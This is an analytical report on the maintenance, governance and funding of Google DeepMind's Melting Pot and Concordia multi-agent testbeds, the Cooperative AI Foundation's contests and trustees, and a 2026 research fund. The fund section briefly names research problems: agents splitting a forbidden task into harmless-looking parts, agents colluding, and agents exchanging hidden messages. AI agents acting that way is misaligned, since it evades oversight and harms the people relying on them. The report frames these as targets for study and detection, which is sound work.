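Software needs maintenance even when its users want no new features, because the programs it depends on keep changing. Concordia is especially vulnerable to these changes because it relies on language models from several companies. In August 2025, its developers had to keep one setting at a single value for OpenAI's models because GPT-5 crashed at any other, according to Google DeepMind's release notes. In March 2026, they replaced two Google packages that were being phased out.

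The two tools have very different maintenance records. The figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' *dm-meltingpot* and Ecosyste.ms' *gdm-concordia*, the tools' release notes, and DepScope's *dm-meltingpot*, an index entry for the package:

| | Melting Pot | Concordia |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release as of spring 2026 | 2.4.0, from 19 December 2024 | 2.4.0, from 6 March 2026 |
| Releases from July 2025 to March 2026 | None | 7 |
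| Recorded code changes by 2025 | 510 | 885 |
| Share made by the main Google DeepMind developers | 80% (three people) | 91% (four people) |
| Downloads in one month of 2025 | 1,283 | 2,768 |

Google DeepMind hasn't abandoned Melting Pot. MeshKore's *meltingpot* (2026), a directory entry, dates Melting Pot's latest activity to 9 April 2026. But much of the recent work may have been routine. In the year to August 2025, an automated dependency updater made 43 of the 44 formal proposals to change the code, according to Ecosyste.ms. The last new scenarios were those from the contest, in June 2024, so the plan to keep extending the suite seems to have stalled.

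A lack of updates does little harm to researchers who want a stable test, since new games or bots would make it harder to compare results with older ones. It is a bigger problem for anyone who was relying on Google DeepMind to add missing topics or make the games cheaper to run.

Concordia gives outsiders a clearer way to contribute to the official version. The main library has a directory for user-made components, according to Google DeepMind's *A library for generative social simulation*, and the developers encourage users to add and help maintain connections to other language models. But by 2025, outsiders had written very little of the code. If the four main developers moved to other work, few people elsewhere would know the library well enough to take over quickly.

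### How Gym outlived its maker's support

Reinforcement learning researchers have already replaced one company's support for a widely used tool. OpenAI released Gym in 2016, and *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes it as a collection of test problems with a common interface. The interface is a set of standard commands, such as starting a game or taking one step in it, that lets any learning program work with any compatible game. OpenAI later stopped maintaining Gym, and volunteers who had contributed to it moved to a copy called Gymnasium, which the non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) lists contributors from universities and Meta as well as Farama.

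Users had a strong reason to support the handover. *PyFlyt* (2023), a paper about simulated drones, reports that the original Gym paper had more than 5,000 citations and that hundreds of libraries of test problems had appeared since its release. Many of these libraries would have stopped working as Gym aged. One university group moved its multi-agent software to Gymnasium because, as it wrote in *EPyMARL 2.0*, the old version of Gym had become "increasingly difficult to install and rely on".

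The move required no redesign, but the group had to change what its games reported at the start and after each step, and it updated several of its own environments to match. Gymnasium's developers also supplied a program that converts games with other interfaces. Users most needed to preserve the interface, which is small compared with all the games that use it.

Some of the same conditions hold for Google DeepMind's tools. The Apache licence permits a handover, and Farama could be a suitable maintainer. It has taken on other projects, including ViZDoom, a test based on a video game, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023). Melting Pot already works with PettingZoo, a multi-agent counterpart to Gymnasium, so users wouldn't have to learn a new interface.

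The main difficulty is that few people have a reason to do the work. Ecosyste.ms lists four packages that depend on Melting Pot and none that depend on Concordia, while hundreds of libraries are built on Gym. People had copied Melting Pot's code 155 times on GitHub by March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's page there, but copying takes one click, and many people never change their copies.

New maintainers of Melting Pot would also need to look after the games, several hundred scenarios, the trained bots and the separate engine underneath, as well as the interface. According to the engine's page, *dmlab2d*, on the Python software site PyPI, its developers supply ready-made versions for only a few recent releases of Python. On other systems, users may have to edit the instructions for building the engine.

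Concordia would be easier to take over than Melting Pot in one respect, because its engine is part of the library and it has no trained bots to preserve. But its new maintainers would have to keep it working with every language model that users wanted to connect. A group that needs only one experiment can avoid most of this work by staying on an old version for as long as its language model remains available. The 2024 contest's entries will have to stay on an old version unless someone adapts them.

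## Organisers, trustees and money shared by the lab and the charity

Users can change Melting Pot and Concordia, but most start from the games, bots and scores that came with them. The organisers chose these for the two contests, and more of the organisers worked at Google DeepMind than anywhere else. The Cooperative AI Foundation also had input, but two of its five trustees now work at Google DeepMind.

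### Who organised the contests

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists nine organisers for the 2023 contest. For 2024, the foundation lists 14:

| Main affiliation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 7 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2 | 3 |
| MIT | 2 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 14 |

The table counts Jesse Clifton under the foundation in both years, as *Melting Pot Contest* does. The foundation's page on the 2023 contest now gives his current job at Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's donor.

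Google DeepMind's share of the organisers rose from 44% (four of nine) in 2023 to 50% (seven of 14) in 2024. Eight of the nine people from 2023 returned, and the ninth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, became an adviser. Three of the six newcomers came from Google DeepMind. All four of the company's organisers in 2023 had co-written the original Melting Pot paper, and six of its seven in 2024 had co-written the paper that introduced Concordia.

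The Cooperative AI Foundation was much smaller than Google DeepMind, with an average of six employees in 2024, according to its accounts. The list of organisers included more people from Google DeepMind than the foundation employed. Academics were better represented among the advisers, who numbered four in 2023 and five in 2024. Only one adviser, Natasha Jaques, also worked at Google DeepMind, alongside a post at the University of Washington.

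These counts don't show who made which decision. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the organisers wrote that the contest's designers created the bots, but didn't say which ones. The people who built the software probably did much of this work, because they knew the software best. But the charity's 2023 grant for new test material went to MIT, so at least some of the work may have happened there.

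The choice of language model for the 2024 contest shows why affiliations matter even when a decision is reasonable. A group with no Google staff might also have picked Gemma 2 for its performance and low cost, but half of the group that chose it worked for Google, which owned the model. Entrants had to use Gemma 2 and work around its weaknesses.

### Trustees and staff

The foundation's board has changed a lot since 2021. The table gives the dates from the Charity Commission's *Trustees Cooperative AI Foundation* and the positions from the Cooperative AI Foundation's website:

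| Trustee | Joined | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield (chair) | June 2021 | Professor, Johns Hopkins University |
| Allan Dafoe | June 2021 | Google DeepMind; president of GovAI |
| Audrey Tang | May 2025 | Taiwan's cyber ambassador |
| Jesse Clifton | June 2025 | Macroscopic Ventures |
| Thore Graepel | October 2025 | Google DeepMind; University College London |

Dafoe was at Oxford when he proposed the field of cooperative AI, and has since moved to Google DeepMind. He chaired the board until 14 May 2025, including during the Concordia contest. Graepel has closer links to the tools, since he co-wrote the first Melting Pot paper. He also co-wrote the two papers behind the foundation. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, wrote that he had recently returned to Google DeepMind after working at a biotechnology company. He leads a team there that studies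 what might follow artificial general intelligence.

The board used to include people from rival companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic resigned in March 2025. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was still a trustee when the board approved the 2024 accounts in July 2025, but has since left. Google is now the only large AI company with staff among the trustees.

In other ways the charity has become more independent of the laboratory. Hadfield, an academic, replaced Dafoe as chair. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would become chief executive in October 2026. She came from a strategy role at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Two of the five trustees also can't outvote the other three, although a small board may well defer to the members who know most about the subject.

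Staff and advisers have links to the laboratory as well. Chandler Smith, who was a research engineer at the foundation during the Concordia contest, now appears on its website as an affiliate with a student research post at Google DeepMind. Joel Leibo, who helped make both tools, and Jaques are two of the foundation's seven advisers. But people also move to other employers. Edward Hughes, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that led to the foundation while he was at DeepMind, is now chief scientist at the company Inherent. Akbir Khan, who helped organise both contests, works at Anthropic.

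Such moves are normal in a small field, but someone who hopes to work at a laboratory may hesitate to criticise its software. There is no sign that Smith did, as first author of a report that openly discussed the Concordia contest's faults.

### Conflicts of interest

A trustee's job at Google DeepMind could matter when the charity funds work on the company's tools. Under the rules in the charity's 2024 accounts, a committee that includes outside advisers recommends which applications to fund. The charity's executives make the final decision on grants below £50,000, and the trustees decide on larger ones. MIT's grant for the 2023 contest was $134,175, so the same request today would go to the trustees. Two of the five trustees work for Google DeepMind, whose software the grant would improve, and one of them helped create that software.

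The Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation* lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, but the commission doesn't publish the text of such policies. Charities commonly ask trustees to declare their outside interests and leave the room when one comes up, but the foundation doesn't explain in its accounts when a trustee has to do this. It would be especially useful to know whether the policy covers a grant that benefits a trustee's employer without paying it anything.

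The foundation reported no related-party transactions in 2024, meaning no dealings with people or organisations close to it, such as its trustees, their close relatives or businesses they control. This is reassuring about direct payments, but a grant to a university to extend Google DeepMind's software wouldn't normally count, because the university receives the money and the trustees who work at Google don't control the company.

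The accounts also show that the charity didn't depend on Google for money. Macroscopic Ventures' payment for 2024 was worth about £2.35 million at that year's exchange rate and made up almost all the donations the charity received. The grants the charity paid that year went to PhD students, three American universities and a few small research organisations, and none went to Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind contributed mainly software and staff time, which don't appear in the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts. According to the foundation, Google DeepMind's sponsorship also provided the $33,000 in computing support that entrants received in 2024. If Google DeepMind influenced the foundation, it probably did so through expertise, since the foundation had few people who could have built a test like Melting Pot.

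Overlapping jobs gave people the opportunity to influence decisions, but don't prove that they used it. DeepMind researchers helped to invent the field of cooperation among AI agents, so any charity looking for experts in it would have found many of them there. The same overlap could result from a company steering a charity or from a charity recruiting the best-qualified people. Minutes of the organisers' meetings, early drafts of the scenarios, and records of when trustees withdrew from decisions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

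### What the charity changed

The foundation's 2024 strategy also included working with leading AI laboratories so that research on cooperation would "inform their work". The clearest example of an aim the foundation brought to the contests is differential progress, the idea of advancing cooperative abilities faster than ones that can also do harm.

The organisers of the 2023 contest gave this as their objective, and it fits their decision to leave out Melting Pot's purely competitive games. They also cited the objective in *Melting Pot Contest* as a reason they should have used more than one measure of social welfare.

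However, the aim affected what the organisers said more than how they ranked agents, since they left the bots' rewards out of the score in both years. The concern behind the aim was also older than the charity. Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, had raised it in their 2020 paper. The foundation may have sustained the idea and given it more weight, but it was not the idea's only source.

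The charity's money had a more visible effect on Melting Pot. The four contest games had 22 public scenarios, and 51 new ones brought the total to 73. Google DeepMind added the new scenarios to the official software. A few days later, in July 2024, it added the contest's results and updated its evaluation notebook (a document that combines code with its output) to use those results. Later users can therefore compare their agents' scores with those of outsiders' agents as well as the company's own.

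The organisers reused old bots or made new ones with DeepMind's existing methods, and the suite's main score stayed the same. The grant produced many more tests of a kind DeepMind had already designed. A charity that wanted to change how researchers measure cooperation could have spent some of the money on a second score, which would have needed no new games.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also helped to publicise the company's software. When Google DeepMind released Concordia 2.0, the foundation invited two of its main designers, Alexander Vezhnevets and Leibo, to present the new features on the charity's website. This helped contest entrants who wanted to keep using the library, and it gave Google DeepMind free promotion to the audience it would want to reach. The foundation has also published criticism of contests on the same website, where Caspar Oesterheld later objected to how tournaments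 reward spite.

### The 2026 fund

In June 2026 the two organisations began funding research together. They announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, the British research agency. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund, so two of the five organisations named on the call belong to Google. The partners didn't say how much each would contribute.

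The fund is large for this field. It could pay out nearly three times the total of the 17 grants that the foundation had described by July 2025, and about 75 times what the charity gave MIT for the Melting Pot contest.

Schmidt Sciences offered awards in two tiers, both for projects of one to two years. Tier 1 offered up to $300,000 for pilot studies and other focused work. Tier 2 offered between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, often with several partners. At the maximum award size, the fund could support 10 projects in Tier 2 or 33 in Tier 1.

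The call concerns agents that belong to different people or companies, since no single owner can then switch them all off or rewrite their instructions. It has four priority areas:

| Area | Aim | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Build realistic settings for repeatable experiments | Simulate a marketplace full of buying and selling agents |
| Science of agent networks | Predict what a group will do from what its members are like | Find out if agents can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts |
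| Agent infrastructure | Make systems for identity, reputation and promises safer | Identify an agent that anyone can copy |
| Oversight and control | Notice and stop harm caused by groups of agents | Detect hidden messages between agents that are colluding |

Schmidt Sciences singles out testbeds in this list because researchers in the other areas need somewhere to try out their ideas. The makers of a successful testbed could therefore influence much of that research, as Melting Pot's makers influenced what contest entrants built.

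### Who chooses the projects

Schmidt Sciences manages the call, answers applicants' questions and ran the information sessions. All the partners supporting the fund may consider the applications, so Google DeepMind can help choose projects.

The partners published eight criteria. Five are what researchers would expect from any funder: scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, a suitable team and a reasonable budget. The other three give a better idea of how much control the partners have:

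- **Fit with the agenda.** Applicants have to address the questions that the partners set out, though they don't have to match the listed topics exactly.
- **Philanthropic fit.** Applicants have to show that companies are unlikely to solve the problem for commercial reasons.
- **Conditions from individual funders.** The organisation that pays for a project may add its own limits, which it must record in the award documents.

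The philanthropic criterion makes it harder for Google to use the fund as cheap product development. For-profit companies also can't lead projects, although they can join one led by a university or charity. The last criterion leaves more room for company influence, because Google could attach conditions to projects it paid for. Outsiders can't judge how much this matters until the partners publish who paid for what and on what terms.

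Three of the partners also supplied the ideas. Schmidt Sciences names three papers as the inspiration for the call:

| Paper | Organisation | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Google DeepMind | Very capable AI might arise from a network of specialised agents instead of one system |
| *Scaling Trust* | ARIA | Agents need a secure way to make contracts with each other without a middleman |
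| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Cooperative AI Foundation | Groups of agents can fail in ways that single agents can't, for example by colluding |

All three are easy to recognise in the four areas. The work on identity and commitments is close to ARIA's paper, and the work on collusion is close to the foundation's. The partners also credited earlier research that the call builds on, going back to Marvin Minsky's in 1986. Four of the foundation's five trustees, Clifton, Dafoe, Hadfield and Graepel, helped write some of this research.

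Funders usually support questions they consider important, and people who have studied a subject for years are well placed to choose them. The risk is that applicants will propose work that fits what the funders already believe. The call excludes single-agent safety, so a researcher who thought that networks of agents were a distraction from the dangers of single powerful systems would have had nothing to apply for.

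The area on infrastructure raises a more specific concern. The partners wanted researchers to test and strengthen existing systems, and thought attempts to replace established ones were less likely to succeed. Their example of an existing protocol was A2A, a set of rules that lets agents from different developers exchange messages. Google introduced A2A in 2025 and then handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, but Google would still benefit if academics made A2A safer and nobody built a rival.

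Still, a good argument for the partners' choice is that protocols become more useful as more people adopt them, so a safer alternative with no users wouldn't protect anyone. The partners also criticised existing protocols, including Google's A2A, for putting usefulness before security, which Google would be unlikely to do in an advertisement.

### Who would own the new testbeds

Applicants didn't have to use Melting Pot, Concordia or any other tool from the funders. They could probably use Concordia, but it would need a lot of work to meet the standards in the call. Schmidt Sciences asked for testbeds that can hold a realistic number of agents, reproduce the behaviour of the most advanced models, and contain dangerous behaviour. It also wanted researchers to be able to repeat each other's experiments and know when the results apply outside the simulation.

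Melting Pot is good for repeating experiments because its bots don't change and ordinary code determines what happens. But its pixel games bear little resemblance to the work of agents that write, negotiate and use software. Concordia can run advanced language models, but a game master that relies on one may produce a different outcome from the same situation the next time. A new testbed might need strengths from both.

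The ownership terms favour outside researchers, who normally keep the rights to what they create, according to Schmidt Sciences. A university that builds a popular testbed could decide which games to add and how to score them, as Google DeepMind now does for its own tools. The partners also invited proposals for software that lets different testbeds work together. If such software worked, researchers could switch between testbeds more easily, and no single maker would have as much power over the field.

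Money for outsiders may still not produce lasting alternatives. The longest projects run for two years, and Schmidt Sciences usually pays one year at a time, with later payments depending partly on progress. A testbed needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Melting Pot received few updates even with a large company behind it, and a university team would find maintenance harder to pay for after its grant ended. The partners welcomed open tools but did not require all researchers to release their code, so other groups might not be able to take over an abandoned project.

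Researchers would also still depend on companies for the agents. The call asks them to study the most advanced models, which few organisations besides large companies such as Google can build. If a company withdrew a model, researchers might be unable to repeat their experiments even if they owned all of the testbed's code. As a partial remedy, the partners suggested training smaller models to imitate the large ones closely enough for experiments. Researchers could run these copies on their own machines, but they would first have to show that the copies behaved like the originals.

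Google DeepMind said the fund would support a "global network of independent researchers" and that the network's diversity would help make safety standards transparent. The fund could reduce the company's control over the software while giving it a say in choosing the topics. The company would have less say than it did in the contests, where its staff made up about half of the organisers and it supplied the tool. Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the foundation, none of which sells AI products, can all argue for different projects.

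The first awards will show whether the partners choose people who want to replace Google DeepMind's tools or people who want to extend them. Applications closed in August, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. Its blog posts up to 9 September 2026 don't announce any awards, and its list of closed applications includes the call but no recipients.
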